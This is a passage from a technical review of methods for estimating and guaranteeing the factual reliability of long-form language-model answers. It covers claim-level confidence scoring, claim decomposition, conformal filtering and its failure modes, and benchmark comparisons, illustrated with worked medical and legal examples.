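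Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 biographies and 50 topics from LongFact, a set of questions on art, science and other subjects. On the biographies, IUQ had an average AUROC of 0.864, against 0.841 for closeness centrality and 0.833 for plain entailment. On LongFact, the averages were 0.740, 0.714 and 0.723, respectively. IUQ did no better than closeness centrality on GPT-4o's biographies (0.748 against 0.749). Including the inherited doubt raised the average for biographies only from 0.849 to 0.856 on the four models used to test it, so most of the benefit seems to come from asking the questions separately.

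IUQ used about 47% more tokens (words or pieces of words) than the graph method. For GPT-4o alone, the researchers generated 61,161 short answers to examine 485 long ones. They left out replies in which a model declined to answer.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A model can also state its confidence as it writes, which avoids the extra samples. Without training, these estimates are often poor. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to put a confidence number from 0 to 10 after every sentence. During training, a fact-checking model compared each sentence with reference material, and the reward depended on how well the stated number matched the result. For a false sentence, the logarithmic part of the reward is −2.30 at a confidence of 0.9 and −0.69 at 0.5, so the model loses much more reward for a confident error than for a hesitant one.

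The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on biographies, a type of text LoVeC was not trained on. LUQ is a sampling method that applies the entailment comparison to sentences. The calibration error is a version of ECE for sentences that may be partly correct. The last column is the rank correlation between confidence and factual accuracy.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
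|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no special training | 0.212 | 0.253 | 0.108 |
| LUQ | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.638 |
| LoVeC | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.647 |

LoVeC's confidence scores were far better calibrated than LUQ's but ranked the sentences only slightly better. LoVeC was also about 20 times faster than LUQ in a test with another model. Combining the two raised the rank correlation by about five points on average, so they seem to detect partly different errors. LoVeC's training covered only facts that a checker could look up, so it is unclear what score should follow a sentence about normal wear and tear.

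Other methods train models to express doubt in words. Linguistic calibration, introduced by Band and colleagues in 2024, puts phrases such as "I believe" or "I am 70% sure" into the text. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to express uncertainty about specific claims within an answer. They split a model's answers into claims, checked them, and rewrote some of the false ones as statements like "I am not sure when she was born." They first trained the model on these rewritten answers, then trained it to prefer them to versions that doubted true claims and asserted false ones.

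With Llama-3-8B, the number of false claims per biography fell from 20.4 to 4.8. Accuracy among the claims the model still stated firmly rose from 51.9% to 71.4%. A doubt counted as justified if it was specific and the model also failed a direct question about the same fact. In biographies, 71% of the doubts were justified, but on LongFact only 48% were. The rest were vague or concerned facts the model could state correctly when asked.

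The UNCLE benchmark (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes such comparisons fairer by specifying which facts a long answer must cover. A question about *The Godfather*, for example, asks for its director, release date and running time. *UNCLE* treated a fact as unknown to a model if the model failed a short question about it five times out of five. Although the prompts told the models to express uncertainty wherever they were unsure, none of the ten models did so for more than 6% of the unknown facts in its long answers. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

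Training on long answers raised Llama-3-8B's figure from 1.1% to 40.7%. But the share of known facts that it stated correctly fell from 81.6% to 57.6%, and the overall share of facts it handled properly barely changed (50.7% before, 51.1% after). Training on short answers raised the long-answer figure only to 13.4%, so learning to express doubt about a single fact evidently did not carry over well to a paragraph.

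Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, explain that rewarding accuracy and calibration together can be a mistake because, as a model's claims become more accurate, it can earn most of the reward by giving them all high confidence. They therefore trained the confidence scores first, then the claims, and excluded the words and numbers expressing confidence from the second round. On FactBench, a set of open-ended factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667. On biographies, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a clearer success, with low stated confidence on most of the errors that remained after calibration training.

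A model's past results can also be used to correct its stated confidence, without retraining. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores each task with the model's stated confidence and whether it succeeded. For a new task, the method finds 50 similar ones on which the model stated similar confidence. If the model succeeded on 30 of them, the estimate from the record is 0.6, even if the model said 0.9. The model then reads the record and states its confidence again, and the final estimate is the average of the two numbers.

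This method's AUROC matched or beat that of ten-sample agreement in 23 of 24 comparisons, and it needed only one generated answer. The tasks included reasoning problems, code and actions in simulated environments, all of which could be graded by a program or a model with the solution. Testing the method the same way on legal advice would need expert graders.

### Combining the scores

Suppose a patient asks about metformin and gets this (invented) reply, with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three claims:

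> Metformin is a common first drug for type 2 diabetes. Taking it with food can reduce stomach upset. People with severe kidney disease should not take it.

| Rule | Score for the answer | What the patient reads |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.53 | All three claims |
| Minimum | 0.20 | All three claims |
| Remove claims below 0.4, then average | 0.70 | The first two claims |

The third claim is a contraindication, a reason not to take the drug. Filtering removes it and leaves two true sentences, which could lead a patient with severe kidney disease to take metformin. Filtering also raises the answer's score from 0.53 to 0.70. The entailment scorer gives a claim 0.2 even when eight of ten sampled answers simply omit it, so the warning's low score need not mean that the model had low confidence in it.

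Filtering appears to work much better on biographies. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. A language model can then write a new answer from the remaining claims. A missing true detail probably won't harm someone reading about a politician's life, but accuracy measured only on the remaining claims doesn't show how much true information was removed.

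The minimum at least draws attention to the warning, and a clinic could send every answer with a low minimum to a pharmacist. But one odd claim can give a good answer a low score. Bouchard and colleagues found that using the minimum instead of the average lowered the correlation with an answer's overall accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. They still consider it a reasonable choice for high-risk uses, where missing one unsupported claim matters more than misjudging the average.

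High scores for every claim can give a misleading impression of the whole answer. If an answer has twenty claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Each claim would need a probability of about 99.7% for the whole answer to have a 95% chance of being correct. Errors in a real answer are rarely independent, as the invented career shows. With the same 95% scores, the chance that all twenty claims are true would be 95% if they were always either all true or all false, and zero if exactly one were false every time. The separate scores are the same in all three cases, so they can't be used to tell which one applies.

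Another approach gives dangerous claims more weight. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VetScore*, did this for answers to veterinary questions. Their system verifies claims against cited excerpts, so it does not estimate uncertainty, but the weighting could be used for either purpose. A language model rates the harm *w* that could follow if a vet acted on the claim and it was wrong, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). With *v* = 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one, the score is

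$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i^{2.426}(1-v_i)}{\sum_i w_i^{2.426}}$$

The exponent gives a claim rated 5 about 50 times the weight of a claim rated 1.

Replacing *v* with the confidence scores gives a weighted score for the metformin reply. If its three claims have harm ratings of 3, 1 and 5, that score is 0.36, well below the plain average of 0.53. But deleting the warning raises the score to 0.87. The harm rating measures what could happen if someone follows a false claim, whereas the danger here is that the patient never sees a warning that is true.

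Harm is also hard to rate consistently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the veterinary annotators' agreement was 0.62 on whether an excerpt supported a claim but only 0.46 on harm. Weighting still brought the system's scores closer to the experts' when the score measured the total amount of unsupported, potentially harmful content. Proportional scores like the one in the formula worked about as well without weights.

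### What splitting loses

Medical advice is often conditional. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) quotes a sentence telling a patient that if the tests are rare or uncommon, the doctors may recommend a specialist. FActScore, a widely used method developed on biographies, split this sentence into separate claims, including "The tests are rare" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist." The original sentence never asserted the first claim, and the second omits the condition, so a program that checks it can't take into account that the advice applied only to some patients.

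Splitting an answer into claims can also lose the strength of a recommendation. In another of their examples, someone answering a question about rapid weight loss mentions laxatives but says they do not recommend them. Even MedScore, the researchers' improved splitter, produced the claim "Using laxatives is mentioned as a method for weight loss," which is accurate but omits the advice against them.

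Legal advice often depends on whether one statement follows from another. "The landlord sent no list of deductions within 21 days, so he must return the whole deposit" contains a fact and a conclusion. Splitting the sentence lets a program score each of them, but not whether the conclusion follows from the fact. The fact might be certain and the conclusion true for some other reason, while the argument that the tenant plans to put in a letter is wrong. Some conformal methods try to keep dependent claims together.

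Omissions are harder still, because a missing claim has no score. If the metformin reply had never mentioned kidney disease, its average would have been 0.70 from the start. Kartáč et al. and Huang et al. both acknowledge that their methods do not measure omissions. A graph built from several answers could reveal a warning that is missing from one answer but present in most of the others, though not one that the model always omits.

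### How the splitter changes the result

Huang and colleagues ran three splitters on the same 300 medical answers and showed how much depends on the choice of splitter. Doctors had written the answers on Reddit, and a language model had expanded them with explanations and sympathetic remarks. VeriScore is a splitter designed to extract only verifiable claims.

| Splitter | Claims per answer | Judged true by GPT-4o | Supported by medical texts |
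|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 32% | 45% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 70% | 63% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 82% | 65% |

The answers were identical, so the 50-point range in GPT-4o's judgements came entirely from how they were split into claims. When the researchers examined three answers by hand, they found that only 14 of FActScore's 75 claims were valid, compared with 28 of MedScore's 39 and 9 of VeriScore's 10. VeriScore's proportion of valid claims is high partly because of what it leaves out. It found no claims in 44 of the 300 answers.

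These results are from verification, but a confidence scorer would start from the same claims. A fragment such as "The tests are rare" would get a low entailment score when compared with the other answers, regardless of the model's knowledge of the tests.

Splitting an answer too finely can also raise its score. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that trivial claims easily inflate the share that a checker accepts. For example, "The patient has a condition" and "The condition has a name" would both pass. Splitting too coarsely causes a different error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker may accept a claim with several parts when the evidence supports only some of them, so a claim with the right diagnosis but the wrong date could pass.

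Splitting may not always help. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that it barely changed GPT-4's fact-checking and had mixed results for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. Those claims typically contained only two to four facts each, so the result is weak evidence about whole paragraphs. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) helps explain the mixed results. On one set of claims, splitting raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by about six points when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. When each came with the evidence for the whole claim instead, splitting gave almost no benefit on that set and lowered the score by nearly seven points on another.

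Several repairs are fairly simple. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends discarding any claim that the original text does not support, after finding that the text supported only 86% of one splitter's claims. This would remove "The tests are rare", but a judge that overlooked a missing "if" would still keep a recommendation to see a specialist that the original text made only conditionally. MedScore instructs the splitter to keep conditions and context, and 10% of its claims were incomplete, compared with 23% for FActScore. Kartáč and colleagues also give the splitter the preceding text, and found mostly minor problems in 11 of 120 passages.

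Keeping conditions attached to claims would help with the metformin reply. If the splitter produced "Metformin is a common first drug, but not for people with severe kidney disease", a filter could no longer delete the warning and keep the recommendation. But when sampled answers recommend metformin without mentioning kidneys, the entailment scorer would give this longer claim a lower score than the recommendation alone, because those answers don't entail the warning.

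## What conformal methods guarantee and when the guarantee fails

The filter in the metformin example removed every claim that scored below 0.4, but that cut-off was a guess. Conformal prediction calculates the cut-off from past answers that someone has checked. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapted this method to long-form answers and called the result conformal factuality. The user chooses an error rate, such as 10%, and at least 90% of the filtered answers should then contain no false claims.

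### Finding the cut-off

The calculation uses *n* past answers. A program has split each one into claims and scored them, and a person has marked every claim true or false. A claim survives filtering only if it scores above a cut-off. The required cut-off for each past answer is the lowest one at which every surviving claim is true, which is the score of the highest-scoring false claim. For example, if an answer's four claims score 0.9 (true), 0.7 (false), 0.6 (true) and 0.3 (false), its required cut-off is 0.7, which also removes the true claim at 0.6. An answer with no false claims needs no filtering, so its required cut-off is 0.

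Let *r*₁ to *r*ₙ be the required cut-offs of the past answers and α the error rate. The cut-off *q* for new answers is the *k*-th smallest of these values, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up.

The proof is short. The new answer has a required cut-off too, *r*ₙ₊₁, although nobody knows it because nobody has checked the claims. If *r*ₙ₊₁ is at most *q*, the filter deletes every false claim, and if it is higher, at least one false claim survives. Without ties, the filtered answer is therefore entirely true exactly when *r*ₙ₊₁ is among the *k* smallest of all *n* + 1 values. Exchangeability means that one could shuffle the past and new answers together without changing their joint distribution, so the new answer is equally likely to have any of the *n* + 1 ranks. Hence

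$$P(\text{every surviving claim is true}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

Mohri and Hashimoto break ties with a little random noise. Rounding up adds less than 1/(*n* + 1) to the success rate, so the filter isn't much stricter than it needs to be. The proof requires no assumptions about the model or the quality of the confidence scores. The guarantee would hold even with random scores, but some false claims would then score high, and the filter would have to delete nearly everything.

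### Nineteen past answers, then nine

Suppose a clinic has 19 checked answers and accepts an error rate of 10%. Since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, it uses the 18th smallest required cut-off. In order, the (invented) values are

> 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.21, 0.24, 0.30, 0.33, 0.37, 0.41, 0.44, 0.48, 0.52, 0.55, 0.59, 0.63, 0.66, 0.71, 0.78, 0.92

and the 18th is 0.78. The new answer's own value is equally likely to fall in any of 20 positions: below the first value, between two neighbours, or above the last. The filter fails only if it falls between 0.78 and 0.92 or above 0.92, and two chances in 20 make 10%.

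The three claims about metformin scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.78, the patient reads only that metformin is a common first drug for type 2 diabetes. The answer counts as a success because that claim is true, even though the filter deleted the warning about kidney disease. To keep the warning, the clinic would need a cut-off below 0.2, which with these 19 answers would mean accepting an error rate of 85%.

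Suppose the clinic has only nine checked answers and wants an error rate of 5%. Since (9 + 1) × 0.95 = 9.5, which rounds up to 10, *k* is 10, but there are only nine values to choose from. Using the highest of the nine would be too lenient, because the new answer has a 10% chance of needing a higher cut-off than all of them. No finite cut-off can guarantee the 5% error rate, so the filter deletes every claim. The guarantee still holds formally, because an empty answer contains no false claims.

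Guaranteeing an error rate of α requires at least 1/α − 1 checked answers, which is 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. At these minimums, the cut-off depends on a single past answer. With 19 answers and a 5% error rate, it is the highest value in the list, 0.92, which comes from one confident mistake and would remove all three metformin claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three sets, and checked the claims themselves. They scored each claim by the number of times it appeared in five other sampled answers. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. It removed the date of birth and three award nominations from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*. On search-engine questions, filtering removed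 roughly a quarter of the claims and raised the share of answers free of false claims by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing only a tenth of the claims.

### An average over questions

The 90% is a success rate over many questions, not the chance that the answer for this patient is right. Suppose 90% of a clinic's questions are routine and the filter succeeds on 95% of them, while the other 10% concern drugs in pregnancy and it succeeds on only 45%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%, which meets the guarantee, but an answer about drugs in pregnancy is more likely than not to contain a false claim. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) warns that results may be systematically worse than average on the most safety-critical questions.

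The 90% is also an average over the sets of past answers that the clinic might have checked. For the set it did check, the real success rate may be higher or lower. If the 19 answers are independent draws, about one set in twelve produces a cut-off that succeeds less than 80% of the time. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions into halves, one to set the cut-off and one to test it, the success rate had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

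More labels reduce this variation, and a stricter target can allow for it. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, subtract a safety margin from the target error rate so that, with high probability, the cut-off works for the particular past cases drawn. If the margin is three points, a user who wants 10% errors aims for 7%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of past cases, so halving it takes four times as many. Their method returns several complete answers rather than deleting claims from one, and it guarantees that at least one answer is correct, but the patient still has to work out which.

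### Cut-offs for groups and for single questions

The most direct way to fix uneven success is to calculate a separate cut-off for each group of questions, using only that group's past answers. The proof then applies within each group, so the clinic in the example could guarantee 90% for questions about pregnancy and 90% for the rest. But each group needs its own checked answers, at least nine for a 10% error rate and preferably many more. Patients also belong to several groups at once. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, which would require at least 9,216 checked answers.

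Cherian and colleagues handle overlapping groups by making the cut-off a function of the question's features. They fit it by quantile regression, which with a 10% error rate penalises a cut-off that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The fitted function therefore settles where about one past answer in ten needs a stricter cut-off than it got. The regression also includes the new answer, trying out possible values for its unknown required cut-off. If *X* stands for the question's features and *T* is 1 when every surviving claim is true and 0 otherwise, a randomised version of the method satisfies

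$$E\bigl[f(X)\,\bigl(T-(1-\alpha)\bigr)\bigr]=0$$

for every function *f* in a family chosen beforehand. If *f* is 1 for questions about pregnancy and 0 for all others, the equation means that the success rate on questions about pregnancy is exactly 1 − α. With enough functions, it holds for many overlapping groups together. A guarantee for each individual question would require the equation to hold for every possible *f*. Without further assumptions about the data, only a filter that leaves nothing informative can achieve that.

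They tested this on short biographies of people in Wikipedia, grouped by how often readers viewed each person's page. With a single cut-off, the success rate varied with the person's popularity. The conditional cut-off kept it close to the target in every group by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones. The guarantee was weaker than usual, allowing up to three false claims per biography. A stricter guarantee would have left little text, because the confidence scores did not track the truth closely enough.

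Their second method, level-adaptive conformal prediction, keeps most of the answer and lowers the stated guarantee instead. When GPT-3.5 answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole reply, whereas a 63% guarantee preserved almost all of it. The stated percentages are calibrated within groups, so among similar questions for which the system states 70% to 80%, between 70% and 80% of the filtered answers are entirely true. The filtered answer is more informative than an empty reply, and the percentage shows how weak the evidence is, since at 63% more than one such answer in three contains a false claim. The clinic must still decide whether to show a patient such an answer.

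Both methods need someone to choose the groups or features. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by learning from the wording of the question. Its method splits the labelled answers into two parts. It uses the first part to train a small neural network to predict how much uncertainty a question's claims can have before a false one is likely to get through. For the second part, it divides each answer's actual limit by the predicted one and calculates an ordinary conformal cut-off from the ratios. The guarantee holds even when the network predicts badly, because its training doesn't use the second part, but it is still only an average over all questions.

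They generated 300 answers in each of eight categories and aimed for 80% success. The table shows the success rates for three of these categories with Gemma-3 12B. The last row shows the average distance from the target across all eight categories, in percentage points. Only the last two methods use the category labels.

| Category | One cut-off | Learned from wording | One per category | Cherian and colleagues |
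|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Events | 74% | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| Movies | 88% | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| Average distance | 6.45 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 2.12 |

The learned cut-offs came close to those calculated separately for each category, though their results varied more between random splits of the data. They did not keep more of the text than a single cut-off did. With either method, the filter removed 81% to 82% of the correct claims and left fewer than five claims per answer on average. Adapting the cut-off spreads the errors more evenly between kinds of question, but it doesn't make the confidence scores better at separating true claims from false ones.

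### Keeping an argument together

A filter that treats claims separately can also remove steps that an argument needs. If only the claim that the landlord must return the whole deposit scores above the cut-off, the tenant sees that conclusion without the reason for it.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to draw a graph that links each claim to the earlier claims it relies on. The method keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything that claim relies on. It calculates the conformal cut-off over these connected sets of claims, counting a past answer as a success only if each remaining step follows from the question, accepted facts and the steps before it. A simpler method is to filter as usual and then delete any claim whose supporting claims were removed. This also produces coherent answers, but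 it exceeds the target success rate and deletes more than necessary.

On competition mathematics problems, their method reached 90% success while keeping close to 80% of the claims. GPT-4 made relatively few mistakes on these problems, so there was less to delete than in biographies. GPT-4 originally got 28% of the problems wrong. When the researchers asked it to complete its own solutions, filtered at a 5% error rate, this fell to 10% with coherent filtering but only to 26% with ordinary filtering.

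The method relies on the language model to find the links between claims. GPT-4o struggled with long solutions, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical, with claims supporting one another in circles. A legal argument has more structure than a biography, so the approach could plausibly work there. In the metformin example, the filter could still keep the recommendation of the drug and delete the kidney warning, because the warning relies on the recommendation but the recommendation does not logically rely on the warning.

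### Weighting past answers when the questions change

All these guarantees need exchangeability, which fails when the new questions differ systematically from the old ones. A clinic that labels its past answers and then opens a pregnancy service has changed the mix. One remedy is to give more weight to the past answers that resemble the new questions. The weight for a question with features *x* is

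$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

where the two *p*'s are how common such questions are now and how common they were among the labelled ones.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to multiple-choice questions. A program turns each question into a numerical summary of its meaning, and a classifier trained to distinguish old questions from new ones supplies the weights. The method needs a batch of new questions but not their answers. It adds a weight for the new case equal to the largest existing weight and treats that case as needing an infinite cut-off.

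The same arithmetic applies to deleting claims. Suppose the two past answers with the highest required cut-offs, 0.78 and 0.92, were about pregnancy and now count twice as much as the other 17. The total weight is 17 + 4 + 2 = 23, and 90% of this is 20.7. The values up to 0.78 have a total weight of 19, which is below 20.7, and those up to 0.92 have a total weight of 21, so the cut-off rises from 0.78 to 0.92.

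Lin and colleagues set cut-offs on one subject and tested them on another, using 16 models and all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. They wanted each model to return a set of options that included the right one 90% of the time. With ordinary conformal prediction, several models fell short of 90% on more than half of the pairs, and every model fell well short on some. Weighted conformal prediction raised the median success rate for every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, but it made the sets somewhat larger.

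The repaired guarantee is weaker. Its lower bound is 1 − α minus a penalty for how differently the scores behave in the old and new subjects, and nobody can measure that penalty without labels for the new questions. Weighting also can't correct for a change in the facts. If a state extended its deposit deadline from 21 to 30 days, tenants would keep asking the same questions and the weights would stay the same, but some claims labeled true in the past would now be false. Lin and colleagues add that open-ended answers would need new scores and new tests.

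*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) deals with the narrower case in which the kinds of question stay the same and only their proportions change. The method uses a classifier to estimate which kind a new question is and weights the past cases accordingly. If nobody has defined the kinds, it uses the most similar past questions instead. The tests on language models used short answers.

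### Whoever labelled the past answers

In the proof, "true" means whatever the person who checked the past answers marked as true. Mohri and Hashimoto note that the guarantee holds for any judge, whether a domain expert, a crowd worker or an automatic fact-checker. The choice of judge hardly matters for a claim such as the date of a blood test.

In the biopsy example, the guarantee depends on who labels the past answers. If one pathologist labels them all, the method guarantees that this pathologist would find nothing to reject in 90% of the filtered answers. A colleague who draws the line between atypia and harmless change differently might find something to reject in many more of them. Rubin-Toles and colleagues acknowledge the same limit even for mathematics, where annotators may disagree about whether a step needs justification.

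Mohri and Hashimoto labelled claims as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and counted subjective claims as correct. The claim that the sofa shows normal wear and tear might therefore count as correct even if a judge would reject it. A lawyer labelling the same answers might mark the claim false, but the tenant would see the same "90% guaranteed" in either case.

A defender of conformal prediction can reply that every measure of accuracy depends on someone's labels, and that this method at least makes the choice of labeller explicit. The clinic could mark a past claim as true only when every member of a panel accepts it. The method would then guarantee that, in 90% of cases, no member of a similar panel would object to anything left in the answer. That is useful to know about a contested judgement, but the stricter labelling would probably raise the cut-off considerably, and the claims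 on which experts differ would be among the first removed.

Labels can be wrong as well as contested. If 5% of filtered answers would pass the labeller but contain an error that a better-informed expert would find, a 90% guarantee falls to 85%.

### Tests with retrieved references

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested conformal filtering in this setting in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* They always supplied a reference text with enough information to answer the question, so poor retrieval could not cause failures. The tasks were biographies of 601 people, competition mathematics problems and questions people had typed into a search engine. The researchers used 13 open models from four families. GPT-5 nano, a small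 commercial model, split the answers into claims and labelled them.

In most of the tests, the program that scored the claims could read the reference too, so its scores came largely from checking claims against it rather than estimating uncertainty. That should have made filtering easier. But with every scoring method, the filter kept few true claims when the target was high, and it often returned nothing.

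The usual success rate hides this problem because it counts an empty answer as correct. Suppose a filter empties 60 of 100 answers and leaves a false claim in 10 of the other 40. Its success rate is 90%, but a quarter of the non-empty answers contain a false claim. Chen and colleagues therefore also report how many answers are non-empty, how many of those are entirely true, and whether a filtered answer still contains enough to answer the question.

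Mohri and Hashimoto had already warned that the guarantee does not ensure a useful answer, though in their own test most biographies lost about half of their claims rather than all of them. An empty answer can be acceptable in a clinic with staff to spare, if it sends the question to a doctor, but it doesn't help a tenant who has nobody else to ask. The longer-term remedy is better scores, which may not require bigger models. On biographies, a small entailment model did at least as well as language models that needed over 100 times as much computation, and larger language models were not consistently better at scoring than smaller ones.

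Chen and colleagues then deliberately broke exchangeability. Keeping the tasks the same, they set the cut-off using 50 labelled GPT-4 answers from Mohri and Hashimoto's study and filtered a different model's answers. For comparison, they also set it using 50 of that model's own answers. With GPT-4's answers, the success rate could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large for mathematics. Some entailment scorers seemed to withstand the change with Qwen3-4B, though they deleted many more true claims, and they did worse with Llama-3.2-3B.

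A defender of conformal methods would say that the theorem never covered this case and that the remedy is to label answers from the model in use. Chen and colleagues give the same advice, which is sound as long as the clinic knows when the model changes. But each change requires a new set of labels, and a commercial provider may update its model more often than a clinic can find doctors to mark the answers.

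In the last set of tests, the researchers had GPT-5 nano rewrite 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers as plausible errors. They kept a rewritten claim only if the model judged that it might have produced the claim itself. They did not alter the past answers used to set the cut-off. The success rate dropped sharply as the share of rewritten claims rose, and for mathematics it fell quickly even at 10%.

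If the scorer can't tell planted false claims from true ones and 10% of the claims are planted, a filtered answer that keeps five claims has at most a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being entirely true. If 25% are planted, the chance is at most 24%.

One objection is that this attack is artificial, because a model's ordinary mistakes would also appear in the past answers and so affect the cut-off. Chen and colleagues tested this by planting false claims in the past answers too. With 25% planted in the new answers, planting 10% in the past answers left the success rate far below the target. Planting 25% brought it back to the target, which supports the objection. But far more answers then came back empty, because the scorer still could not distinguish the planted claims from the true ones, and only a very strict cut-off would remove them. This fix also requires knowing how common such errors will be,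 which a clinic can learn only by checking a sample of recent answers.

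## Benchmark comparisons of short and long answers

A conformal filter can keep most of an answer only if its scores separate true claims from false ones. Papers that propose a new score usually compare it with a few others, so it is hard to tell how good the best methods are or how much worse they do on longer answers. A few studies give clearer evidence by running many methods on the same answers, though their results depend heavily on how the researchers judged which answers were right.

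### Nineteen methods on short questions

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 methods on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Seven, including semantic entropy, use the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Another seven compare sampled answers with one another, three read the model's internal state, and two ask the model to assess its own answer. The main measure was the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for rejecting every wrong answer before any right one.

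A working system needs a cut-off, although PRR does not. The researchers therefore set cut-offs meant to catch a given share of the wrong answers, then measured the share they caught on 1,000 new questions. When the cut-offs for Llama's trivia answers came from other trivia questions, semantic entropy missed its targets by 3.5 percentage points on average. P(True), which uses the probability of the word "True" when the model judges its own answer, did equally well. When the cut-offs came from mathematics problems, semantic entropy missed by 7.3 points and P(True) by 25.5. Only three of the 19 methods stayed within ten points of their targets in every test. A clinic that borrowed a cut-off from a public benchmark could catch far fewer errors, or send its staff far more questions, than it intended.

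Typing errors and earlier conversation made little difference to most methods. Telling the model to be confident and avoid hesitation harmed performance more, especially for methods based on GPT-4o-mini's word probabilities. A company that tells its chatbot to sound decisive may therefore make the chatbot's errors harder to detect.

Because the methods often disagree, Bakman and colleagues also combined them, using 100 labelled answers to put the scores on a common scale. The table gives the PRR for two of these combinations.

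| | Trivia, Llama | Trivia, GPT-4o-mini | Mathematics, Llama | Mathematics, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Plain average of rescaled scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model fitted to calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

A plain average gave the largest gain, 0.06, but it did worse than the best single method on mathematics. The linear model never did worse than the best single method. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of combining methods, because a developer would not know in advance which single method would be best.

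### The same methods on paragraphs

Most of these methods take one question and one short answer. To use them on longer text, the researchers split each answer into claims and tried three approaches. The first and simplest treats the claim as a reply to the original request. In the second, a language model writes a question that the claim would answer, and the method scores the claim as a reply to that question. In the third, the model also answers the new question. If the model's answer matches the claim, the method scores the model's answer. Otherwise, the claim gets the maximum uncertainty.

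The third approach generally worked best and the simplest worst. Averaging over five questions per claim almost always improved the results. PRR was still noticeably lower than on trivia, and it was lower for a question set covering 38 topics than for biographies.

This is evidence that confidence estimates are less reliable for longer answers, but it doesn't show that length is the cause. The long-answer test had only 50 questions in each set, covered different subjects from the trivia, and used a different procedure to decide which claims were true. A cleaner test would ask about the same facts in both short and long form. The UNCLE benchmark by Yang and colleagues does this, with paired short and long questions about more than 1,000 people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. So far, though, researchers have mainly used it to test whether models express their doubts in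 words.

### Long reasoning with a short answer at the end

Researchers have studied calibration less than ranking. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, using 685,000 responses from up to 20 models to science and mathematics questions. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest set of problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

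Of the four methods compared on the same stored responses, only answer consistency was well calibrated. It applies sampling to the final answer, so its confidence is the share of ten responses that reach the same conclusion.

The other three methods failed in different ways. When asked for a confidence figure, most models gave the same few high numbers. P(True) was usually close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. Müller and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In most of the model families they tested, it pushed nearly all the probability onto a single option. Recalibration can't fix such scores because they no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. The last method multiplies together the confidence values of all the tokens, so its scores shrink toward zero as the text gets longer. At 0.99 per token, a 1,000-token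 response would score about 0.00004.

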